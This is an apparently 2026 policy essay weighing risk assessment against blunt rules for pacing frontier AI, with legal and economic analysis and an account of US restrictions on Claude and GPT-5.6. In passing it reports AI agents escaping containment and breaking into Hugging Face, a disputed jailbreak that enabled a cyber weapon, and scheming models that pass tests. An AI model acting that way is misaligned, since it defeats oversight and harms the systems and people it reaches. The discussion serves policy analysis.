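Delays on internal use vary more. A rule that covers every model doesn't require assessing any of them individually. Under annawang's proposal, a family of models is covered once any version becomes substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer initially makes that comparison, and pays a penalty if it wrongly claims that its model is exempt.

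Liability law postpones the judgement of risk until after an accident, unless it makes developers strictly liable. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants AI companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care. Insurance depends on risk assessment most of all, because an insurer has to price the risk of each major model before any accident happens.

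Setting minimum safeguards requires judging which dangers are common or severe enough to justify protecting every model. After that, the main task is to check the protections regularly.

Most of the alternatives still need risk assessment, but less often, and they can use rougher answers. A nine-month study that ends after a model's release is too late to inform that release, but it can inform a threshold that legislators revise every two years. The drawback is that one bad judgement then affects every developer until the next revision.

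In a regime based on risk assessment, someone has to set a limit on risk before anyone can judge whether a company is within it. Developers have struggled to set such limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic's policy did not explain how it had defined its thresholds, and Anthropic admitted to being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

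### If assessors had a perfect detector

In a reply to safety-case-based pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Westover supposes that assessors have a "magic box" that always correctly identifies whether deploying a model in a certain way would cause direct harm. Westover argues that blocking only the deployments the box flagged would still be a bad way to pace AI.

One reason is that when a company gets close to building a model too dangerous to deploy, a thief can take the model, or the recipe for it, and deploy it anyway. This is a strong objection to any rule that examines only deployments. Hubinger's block doesn't answer it either, because the weights already exist while the model is held back. Lifland and colleagues have in mind assessors who judge a company's whole operation and could therefore count poor security against it. But they acknowledge that short-term assessments can't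 easily measure the harm a company does by giving rivals something to steal or copy.

Assessment could also start earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that combines risk assessment with speed limits. According to Parekh's summary, companies would assess risk each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. However, an assessment at the start of training is a forecast, because there is no finished model to test.

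Westover's other main reason is that the box would stop a company too late. This is more convincing for countries than for a single company, which can halt a training run in minutes and whose assessors could demand a wide safety margin. Governments may need many months to negotiate a joint slowdown, and a pause triggered by the box could take them by surprise. Westover adds that a company's promise to stop in future is hard to believe, but that slowing down now, at a real sacrifice, shows the company is serious.

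Finally, Westover worries that a company facing a halt after a bad result will avoid releasing its models or trying them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests, leaving the public knowing less about what models can do. Compulsory testing by outsiders would remove much of the company's choice. *Coordinated pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett, offers another remedy. It proposes that developers coordinate their pauses when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, so that a company that reported a failure would lose less ground to its rivals.

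### Arguments that rest on judgement

Westover's next premise is that today's risk assessments fall far short of a magic box. On this view, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors will have to rely on unprincipled judgement.

The evidence for this is good where the danger is loss of control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* finds that company frameworks fail to meet even the basic standards of a mature industry in several places. MIRI, a research institute that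 wants an international halt to AI development, nonetheless credits Anthropic with recognising that no test can fully reveal what a sophisticated model can do.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* explains why moderate confidence is much easier to reach than high confidence. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) isn't a problem, but have no way to find out whether it is. To move from 80% confidence (odds of 4 to 1) to 99% (odds of 99 to 1), the developer needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a scheming one. Good behaviour in tests isn't nearly enough, because a competent scheming model would behave well too.

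The premise is weaker for cybersecurity, because testers can check directly whether an exploit or a safeguard works. Assessors could therefore probably judge a case about software exploits reasonably well today, while their estimates of takeover risk could easily be several times too high or too low.

The comparison with other industries also looks weaker on closer inspection. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that risk assessment for nuclear plants covers a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, and that drug trials measure effects chosen in advance. AI raises a much broader and vaguer set of risks. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, thought mature AI risk management could take decades.

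### Pressure to approve

Poor evidence can count against the developer, because a company that must stop unless it convinces the auditors should stop when the case is unclear. Westover lists an overlong pause as a smaller worry, since it could let an adversary build powerful AI first. The prediction that dangerous models will get through therefore also depends on there being strong pressure to keep going. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

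Lifland and colleagues agree that companies would pressure assessors and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist. A government could reduce the problem by assigning and paying the assessors itself, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. But those researchers could also have the auditors' readings rechecked, whereas nobody can check an estimate that a company has a 0.8% chance of causing a takeover next month.

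Anthropic's recent conduct counts against Westover's prediction. Parekh reports that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Both decisions are costly. But Anthropic made them itself and describes its measures as experiments, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond if an outside assessor ordered it to stop for nine months.

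Companies would lobby against blunt limits too, perhaps for a cap of 25% instead of 15% or a looser definition of capabilities research. Everyone could see the cap change, but assessors could gradually accept weaker arguments without any published number changing. Pressure from companies is therefore a serious objection to risk assessment where assessors have little to measure, as with loss of control, but much less serious where a second team can repeat the test.

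Westover relies on risk assessment too, citing the Hugging Face break-in and recent security failures as sufficient evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. This judgement about risk is coarse and doesn't require knowing whether a company's monthly risk is 0.6% or 1.7%.

### Blunt limits first

Several proposals would set blunt limits now and rely more on assessment later. Lifland and colleagues would begin with a temporary pause, or skip it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away. The government would then either require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and safety research, or restrict which models they can use for AI research. A risk ceiling would come last because it takes the longest to prepare.

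Westover proposes a similar order, starting with a stopgap. This could be a six-month delay on using new models for AI research, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that purpose, or a tight limit on research compute. Meanwhile, companies would secure themselves against foreign governments and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Westover would then seek an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. Under any of these long-term plans, governments would weigh risk assessments alongside other considerations when deciding how fast AI development should go.

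Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a company must pass before going further, and speed limits that allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks sustainable pacing has to combine them in sequence. Amodei's proposed law would instead include assessments, outside testing and a speed limit from the start. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats evaluating risk and restraining development as separate requirements. This distinction supports building both abilities together, because a government that can measure risk but can't stop a company has little use for the measurement.

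The sequence has a timing problem. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American limits can gain at most a year or so if China doesn't regulate as well. If Karnofsky is right that risk management could take decades to mature, the blunt limits will run out long before assessors are ready. An international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Without one, the government would have to make do with immature assessment. Karnofsky proposes starting with imperfect commitments and revising them often. Assessors could, for example, publish trial verdicts with no legal force while a cap was still in place, so their early mistakes would do less harm.

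The government also has to decide when to impose the limits. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which their team's median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They warn of another case of evaluation lag, in which more dangerous milestones may already have passed by the time people agree that Automated Coder has arrived. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable limits because nobody can time a pause precisely. For example, officials could change how fast a cap rises or adjust the rate of a tax.

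### When to hand over to assessors

A government could test its assessors before relying on them by giving two teams the same evidence and having them work separately. If the teams' estimates usually differ by a factor of three, the government can't use them to enforce a 1% risk ceiling fairly.

Assessors could also forecast events that happen often enough to count, such as AI agents getting past their controls. A regulator can compare the number predicted for the next three months with the number that occur, but nobody can check a 1% chance of AI takeover against experience. Assessors who predict five incidents when there are forty aren't ready to be put in charge.

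A harder test would use models that researchers had trained to hide dangerous behaviour. The regulator would mix these with ordinary models and count how many the assessors caught. If they caught all 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. Even that would only cover the kinds of deception that researchers had thought to build in.

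Assessors should be able to finish before the developer replaces the model, or the developer should have to wait. They should also be independent, and it would be reassuring if they had already told a company to stop at least once and the company had obeyed.

Assessors will probably pass these tests for cybersecurity years before they pass them for loss of control. A cap on research compute can't be lifted for one risk alone, but the government could loosen it in steps, for example from 15% to 20%, as assessors passed the tests for more of the risks. The government should keep auditing how companies use their compute after the handover. Lifland argues that even a block on internal use needs the records from these audits. The government would also need them to restore the cap if the assessors proved too lenient.

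## Whether a blunt rule does less harm than a late judgement

Until assessors can judge models reliably and in time, a government has to choose between two kinds of error. A blunt rule burdens some safe models and misses some dangerous ones. Judging each model separately could in principle avoid both mistakes, but dangerous models go without safeguards until the judgement arrives, and it may still be wrong. To justify rejecting a blunt rule, critics therefore have to show that its errors do more harm than those of late judgement, not just that it is imprecise.

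### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares laws written as rules with laws written as standards. With a rule, lawmakers decide what the law requires before anyone acts, for example a filter on every model above 10^26 FLOP. With a standard, such as a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" models, a court or regulator decides afterwards what counts as unreasonably dangerous. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

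The choice therefore depends partly on how many cases there will be. Suppose a rule costs $20 million more to write than a standard but saves $2 million each time somebody applies it to a model. It would break even after ten models. A speed limit easily recovers its extra cost because it applies to millions of drivers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies only about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, so this rule would have to stay useful for about seven months to break even. Time horizons double almost twice in that time, so the case for a rule is modest on administrative costs alone.

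Kaplow's other main point favours rules more. If people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content later. A standard therefore guides behaviour less as the evaluation lag grows. A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts, but it can't know what an assessor will conclude nine months after release, so it can't build the right safeguards in advance.

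But an early rule can be precise. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow treats how finely a law distinguishes between cases as separate from when its content is decided. Biden's executive order drew a finer distinction in advance by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A late judgement can be crude, as when an assessor decides only whether a risk is "acceptable". Drafters can make an early rule more precise by adding any detail they can observe in advance.

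Case-by-case judgement also needs conditions that AI may not meet. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how drug regulators decide on each product. A drug is a fixed molecule, regulators mostly know what can go wrong with it, and side effects are often common enough in trials for statistics to detect them. An AI model can change after approval when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Case-by-case judgement also still starts with a fairly blunt rule, because somebody has to define which models need approval, and critics have called existing definitions both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

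### Prices and quantities

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) considers a planner who has to control firms without knowing their costs. The planner can order a fixed quantity or set a price and let firms respond. A 15% cap on research compute is a quantity rule, while a tax on each GPU-hour of research would be a price. An ideal instruction would vary with the facts of each case, but Weitzman considers that infeasible because "by the time an ideal schedule was completed, another would be needed". AI evaluators have much the same problem when their tests go out of date.

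His formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²).

σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit. C″, which is positive, is how quickly that cost rises as firms produce more. B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because extra units become less valuable. With σ² = 4, C″ = 1 and B″ = −3, Δ is −4, so the quantity works better. If B″ is −0.5, Δ is +1 and the price works better.

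A price lets firms with high costs do less, which saves money, but the planner can't be sure how much all firms will do in total. That uncertainty matters most when falling slightly short does great harm. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to fly is inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes. Security for model weights is similar, since protection that almost keeps thieves out is worth little. A price such as liability is more suitable for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, because each one does about as much damage as the last.

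Prices also gain an advantage when many producers have independent costs, because those with the lowest costs produce more. That advantage is smaller with a handful of frontier developers using similar methods. Baldursson et al. (2004) found that allowing for firms' irreversible decisions made no significant difference to the policy conclusions.

This argument is weaker when applied to a research cap, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose disaster becomes likely once companies use a certain share of their compute for research, and that share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Within that range, each extra percentage point adds about the same expected harm, so there is no known threshold to set the cap below. Weitzman still thought that planners who are unsure how the curves bend will often prefer quantities, because quantities are better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes".

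But a blunt quantity rule can also increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's idea to pacing. A ceiling on risk caps the danger in each month and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares of compute set the delay and let the danger vary. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research always delay the most advanced models by a year. Across ten versions of how safety research works, these shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. But if safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by 5.4 points, because slower progress leaves each dangerous model in use for longer. Under a risk ceiling, the delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The total danger is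 also uncertain, because a monthly ceiling limits it only loosely. Across the same ten versions, the ceiling's effect on the chance of catastrophe ranges from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24.

### What the errors cost in one example

In this illustrative example, one model in ten is dangerous, and each model stays in service for 12 months. Safeguards cost $1 million a month. A dangerous model without them causes $50 million of expected harm a month. The example excludes the cost of safeguards on dangerous models because that money is well spent.

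A blunt rule requires safeguards on every model, but misses one dangerous model in five, perhaps because its developer evades the rule. Its average cost per model has two parts:

- Wasted safeguards: 0.9 × 12 × $1 million = $10.8 million.
- Harm from missed models: 0.1 × 0.2 × 12 × $50 million = $12 million.

The rule costs $22.8 million in total. The alternative is to leave every model unprotected for L months until an error-free evaluation is finished, then protect only the dangerous ones. That costs 0.1 × $50 million × L, or $5 million per month of waiting. The rule is cheaper once L exceeds about 4.6 months.

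If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the rule costs about $13.1 million per model, while waiting all 12 months, which means never protecting anything, costs $6 million. The table shows how quickly the answer changes.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Cost of the rule | Cost of a 3-month wait | Cost of a 12-month wait | Rule is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13.1 million | $1.5 million | $6 million | Never, within 12 months |
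| 5% | $17.4 million | $7.5 million | $30 million | 7.0 months |
| 10% | $22.8 million | $15 million | $60 million | 4.6 months |
| 20% | $33.6 million | $30 million | $120 million | 3.4 months |

Assuming that the evaluators' verdict is always correct is generous. If they miss one dangerous model in five and wrongly flag one safe model in ten, and 10% of models are dangerous, a three-month wait costs $24.8 million instead of $15 million. The rule is then cheaper if the wait is longer than about two and a half months.

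A regulator can also combine the two approaches by requiring safeguards from the start and lifting them when a model passes. If the verdict is always right and 10% of models are dangerous, this costs $1.9 million per model for each month of waiting, compared with $5 million without protection. Over a nine-month study, the total is $17.1 million per model, less than under either the permanent rule or nine months without protection. The EU's presumption for large models works similarly, with duties that apply until the developer shows that its model is an exception. The combination works best for safeguards that a developer can easily remove, such as filters. It suits a cap less well, because a company can't recover the research it lost while the cap applied.

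### Deciding without the missing number

The choice in this example depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous, which evaluation was supposed to establish. But a regulator who can lift safeguards later only needs to know whether that share is above about 2.4%, the point at which the harm the safeguards prevent equals the money they waste. Above that point, keeping safeguards on models until they are evaluated is worthwhile, however long that takes.

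A regulator would struggle to check by counting whether the share is above 2.4%. It would need to find about 120 harmless models in a row to be 95% confident that the true share was lower, and there aren't that many frontier models to study. Last year's harmless models would also be weak evidence about this year's. Models of the same generation tend to have similar abilities, so the share could stay near zero for years and then rise sharply once leading developers pass some threshold.

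Officials may at least be able to agree on a range. If they think the share is between 1% and 10%, they can compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. Requiring safeguards wastes a net $0.6 million per model each month if the share is really 1%, while leaving models unprotected costs an extra $3.1 million if it is 10%. An official who wants to keep the largest possible mistake small would require the safeguards. But people who disagree about the danger can still disagree about the range, and the same method would favour leaving safeguards off if the range were 0.1% to 3%.

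Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to many AI risks. They also warn against basing the decision on the worst imaginable outcome, since people can imagine almost any powerful technology ending the world. A regulator could reasonably ask for specific evidence, such as an agent escaping its test environment, before treating a probability of a few percent as plausible.

### Irreversible harm and delayed benefits

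An average cost doesn't distinguish harm that people can repair from harm they can't. An expected loss of $50 million a month could come from steady fraud, or from a 1-in-20,000 chance each month of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurance and compensation can deal with the fraud, but no company could pay for the disaster.

Delaying an irreversible decision also has value. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Publishing a model's weights is such a commitment. Suppose publication would be worth $100 million to society if the model is harmless, which is 90% likely, and would cost $600 million if it is dangerous. Publishing immediately has an expected value of $30 million (90 − 60). If a three-month study would show whether the model is dangerous, and each month of delay loses $10 million of the benefit, then waiting and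 publishing only if the model is harmless is worth $63 million (0.9 × 70).

That advantage disappears if the study takes longer than about six and a half months. If it never produces an answer, the developer has lost the benefits and learned nothing. So anyone who believes that evaluation will always lag too far behind can't justify a pause mainly by what evaluators will learn during it. They need another reason, such as giving hospitals time to repair their software.

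Some dangers also appear only when people use a model. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up may commit society to something dangerous, while waiting postpones the gains. They prove that a cap on how far the firm can scale up by each date, adjusted as the regulator learns more, gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what else the firm will learn. This is a good argument for speed limits over outright bans, but it still requires the missing number, because the regulator in their model sets the cap using a starting probability that the technology is harmful.

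Regulation can also be hard to reverse. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* explains that lasting damage favours acting sooner, while the sunk costs of a policy favour acting later. Charles Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* notes that policy costs often have the larger effect in environmental problems. For AI, the size of the sunk costs depends on the rule. A developer can switch off an unnecessary filter in an afternoon, but a factory that has redesigned its chips around a mistaken requirement will take years to undo the change.

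Whether to act early or wait also depends on how quickly we learn about the risk. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting to cut emissions can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is better if they learn slowly and tipping points may come fast. AI biology is closer to the second case because its studies are slow. Cybersecurity is harder to classify because both testing and progress are fast.

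In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments keep their options open by avoiding heavy regulation for now and spending generously on their ability to regulate later. They argue that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, citing among other examples a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Their advice to build capacity early is sound whichever rules a government later chooses. But delaying the rules keeps options open only if nothing irreversible happens first. An inexpensive safeguard with an expiry date would preserve more options than either a permanent rule or no rule.

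Delaying AI's benefits does harm even if they eventually arrive. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses an argument, which it attributes to McGinnis, that regulators should wait until they know more because AI's benefits are concrete and its existential risks are remote. It replies that under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. The reply is strong for a filter that adds 1% to running costs, but it doesn't settle whether delaying the whole field by a year is cost-effective, which is the point in dispute.

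Gan estimates what customers would lose under a policy that concentrates on safety research first and then resumes development. In the main scenario, under the cheapest version that meets both a risk ceiling and a one-year limit on delay, they lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services, but about half the value of the first two years. A business can perhaps make up for two bad years, but a patient who dies in the second year can't benefit from a medicine that arrives in the third.

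### Whom each design burdens and misses

The designs differ in how people can correct their errors as well as in the errors themselves.

| Design | Whom it wrongly burdens | Whom it misses | How people can correct its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers of large but ordinary models | Developers of small, efficient or distilled models | A developer seeks an exemption; lawmakers change the number |
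| Cap on research compute | Companies doing safe or useful research | Companies that disguise research; users of existing dangerous models | Officials adjust the cap, but can't restore lost time |
| Delay on internal use | Researchers waiting for a harmless model | Companies whose models are still dangerous when the wait ends | Officials change the length; each wait ends by itself |
| Chip controls | Honest owners whose chips fail a check or lose a licence | Owners of older or foreign chips | Inspectors check the chip; the regulator renews the licence |
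| Mandatory processes | Careful developers that promised more than the law required | Developers with vague plans or inadequate tests | Auditors find broken promises; incident reports reveal gaps |
| Liability and insurance | Developers that courts wrongly blame or insurers overcharge | Those whose harm is untraceable or too large to pay for | Courts hear appeals; insurers revise premiums |
| Default safeguards | Researchers whose requests a filter blocks; small developers | People using stolen or downloaded weights | Companies vet users; officials grant exemptions and update the list |
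| Case-by-case judgement | Developers that wait for approval or wrongly fail | Developers whose models are in use before the verdict or deceive assessors | A second team repeats the test |

Most of these corrections start with a complaint from someone the rule burdens. In the earlier example of 100 models, a rule covered 22 safe models and missed two dangerous ones. The developers of the safe models have a reason to appeal, but the two whose models were missed have a reason to keep quiet. If officials respond only to complaints, they will gradually exempt safe models without finding the dangerous ones the rule missed, and developers may also persuade them to exempt some dangerous models it covers.

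Regulators could counter this by testing a random sample of the models that a rule leaves out. In the example, the rule leaves out 70 models, two of which are dangerous. Testing five would give a 14% chance of including at least one dangerous model, while testing 20 would give about 49%. The tests would often finish too late to protect people from those models, but officials could use the results to change the rule for later ones.

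They would have to make sure somebody finished the tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the American regulator approved in 2008, many on condition that the companies carry out further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments.

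## Whether developers may be bound without proof of danger

A rule can do less harm overall than late judgement and still be unfair to some of the people it binds. The developer of a harmless model pays for safeguards that protect nobody from it, and can reasonably ask what it did to deserve them. Its objection has three premises:

- A government must justify any burden it places on someone.
- The justification has to include evidence about whoever bears the burden.
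- Compute thresholds, research caps and default safeguards burden developers without such evidence.

If all three are true, these rules are unjustified no matter how well they work. Winter and Bullock describe a similar political view, which libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer call "permissionless innovation". Under this view, governments should enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone.

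### Evidence about a group and evidence about one developer

Few people would dispute that governments must justify the burdens they impose, and that heavier burdens need better reasons. Punishment also requires evidence about the person punished, so a court can't fine a driver for speeding just because people like him usually speed. Rules that apply in advance don't require such evidence. A speed limit binds drivers without accusing them of anything, and even a skilled pilot needs a licence. Quarantine is a harder case because it is a heavy burden that often falls on healthy people. Health officials need evidence that a traveller was exposed to the disease, but they don't need evidence that she has it, since she may infect others before she shows symptoms. They therefore face a kind of evaluation lag too. In return, quarantine should end when the incubation period does, and people should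 be able to challenge it. Requiring evidence about the burdened party in every case is too strict, but a weaker rule seems right. The heavier the burden, the more directly the evidence should concern the individual, or the sooner the burden should end.

It is less clear whether officials have evidence about developers as a group. Speed limits rest on an enormous number of recorded crashes, and nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. Someone who argues that evaluators always arrive too late can't also claim that they have established how many models are dangerous. This is a problem for supporters of blunt rules, though it is worse for some risks than for others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, so several incidents support a rule that every frontier developer must contain its models. There is no such record for biological weapons,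 and the laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI. A rule aimed at biology therefore has to impose little burden on developers, or rest mainly on how bad the harm could be.

### Who should pay for not knowing

A developer that builds a model nobody fully understands creates uncertainty and earns money from the model. It seems fairer for the developer to bear the burden of that uncertainty than for strangers to. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, follows this idea under the heading "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, with safety data, before selling it.

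This argument is strongest when the developer controls the missing evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about its research, and a company that does this has a weak case when it complains that officials lack proof. The argument is much weaker when nobody knows how to produce the evidence. A chemical company can pay a laboratory for a standard toxicity test, but no laboratory sells a test that shows whether a model is scheming. Requiring a driving licence is fair partly because learners can pass the test, whereas requiring a licence for AI models would be a ban if no developer could pass.

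### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Supporters of blunt rules also argue that a published rule leaves less room for favouritism than an official's judgement about each model. Events in the US in June 2026 support this argument.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that planned a voluntary scheme for government testing of new models up to 30 days before release. Dean Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, quotes the order's clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably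 tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of a jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it sought limits on the use of its models.

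Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised in a notice to begin restoring access the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the two sides settled the matter in private letters. Neither side published a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

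OpenAI got milder treatment. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described this limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The criteria customers had to meet were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. After further government testing, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

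Commerce restricted Anthropic on the basis of a specific claim about a specific model, which is the kind of evidence that critics of blunt rules ask for. But the public couldn't examine that claim, and nobody outside the negotiations knew what standard the model had failed. Evidence about an individual developer therefore isn't enough to make a restriction legitimate. The hostility between Anthropic and the administration makes this an extreme case, and an independent assessor who had to publish reasons would probably do better, even with the wide discretion that a maximum-risk threshold allows. Legislators can also be unfair, by choosing a threshold that happens to catch one company, but everyone can see the threshold and ask who else is above it.

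### Proportionality and precaution in EU law

EU courts test whether a measure is proportionate by asking whether it is suitable for its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. In *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice applied this test to a ban on certain hormones in livestock. Companies argued that the ban had no scientific basis, but the court upheld it. Judges would intervene on a policy of this kind only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate.

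The precautionary principle lets authorities act before they have proof of danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, even though the EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. The court held that authorities didn't have to wait until the danger was certain, but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk and first needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. Under the European Commission's guidance from 2000, precautionary measures should also be consistent with similar measures and open to review as the science improves.

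A required filter for weapons questions would probably pass these tests, because it burdens developers little and there is at least some evidence of the danger. A 15% cap on research compute would be harder to defend. A developer would argue that testing each model is less burdensome, and the EU would have to reply that testing isn't an alternative if the results arrive after the harm. Evaluation lag would then be the main evidence that the cap is necessary, so a court would want proof of the lag. That proof is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. The AI Act's compute threshold is easier to defend than a cap, because a developer can seek an exception by comparing its model with others.

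### Judicial review in the US

The amount of evidence American courts require for a rule depends heavily on who made it. An economic law passed by Congress needs only a rational basis, which the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore bind every large developer without proof that any of them is dangerous, unless the law restricted a protected right such as free speech.

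A court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency doesn't adequately explain it. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. But in *Baltimore Gas*, a nuclear waste case decided the same month, the Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that admits it lacks good evidence, and explains how it chose a threshold anyway, is therefore in a fairly strong position if challenged in court.

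A cap on research compute also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't make decisions of great economic or political importance without clear authorisation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. A cap that rested on an old statute would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

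The June order was harder to challenge as arbitrary, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from that kind of review. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis is weak. Commerce can restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, though it covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face but called the letter "standardless".

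Anthropic has done better against the Pentagon. On 26 March, it won a preliminary victory over the supply-chain label in a federal court in California, according to Faegre Drinker. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) links the court's scepticism to a lack of legal authority, arbitrary action and missing procedural safeguards. Neither dispute depends much on whether anyone has proved Anthropic's models dangerous.

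### Free speech and challenges to state laws

Free-speech law requires more evidence. If a court decides that a rule restricts speech, the government generally has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", as Justice Kennedy wrote in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). Prior restraint, which means forbidding speech before it is published, is even harder to justify. Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* that Will Duffield of the Cato Institute described a 2024 proposal to require permits for advanced AI as prior restraint and called it "abjectly unconstitutional".

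Free-speech law makes some cheap safeguards, such as a required filter, more vulnerable than much more expensive ones, such as a cap on research compute, because the filter controls which answers a model may give and the cap doesn't single out any content. A filter that blocks only extended help with making weapons would probably survive, because the government's interest is so strong. A ban on publishing model weights is less certain, since some American courts have treated source code as protected speech. Even disclosure duties carry some risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. SB 53's safety frameworks are mostly about technical procedures, which should make them easier to defend.

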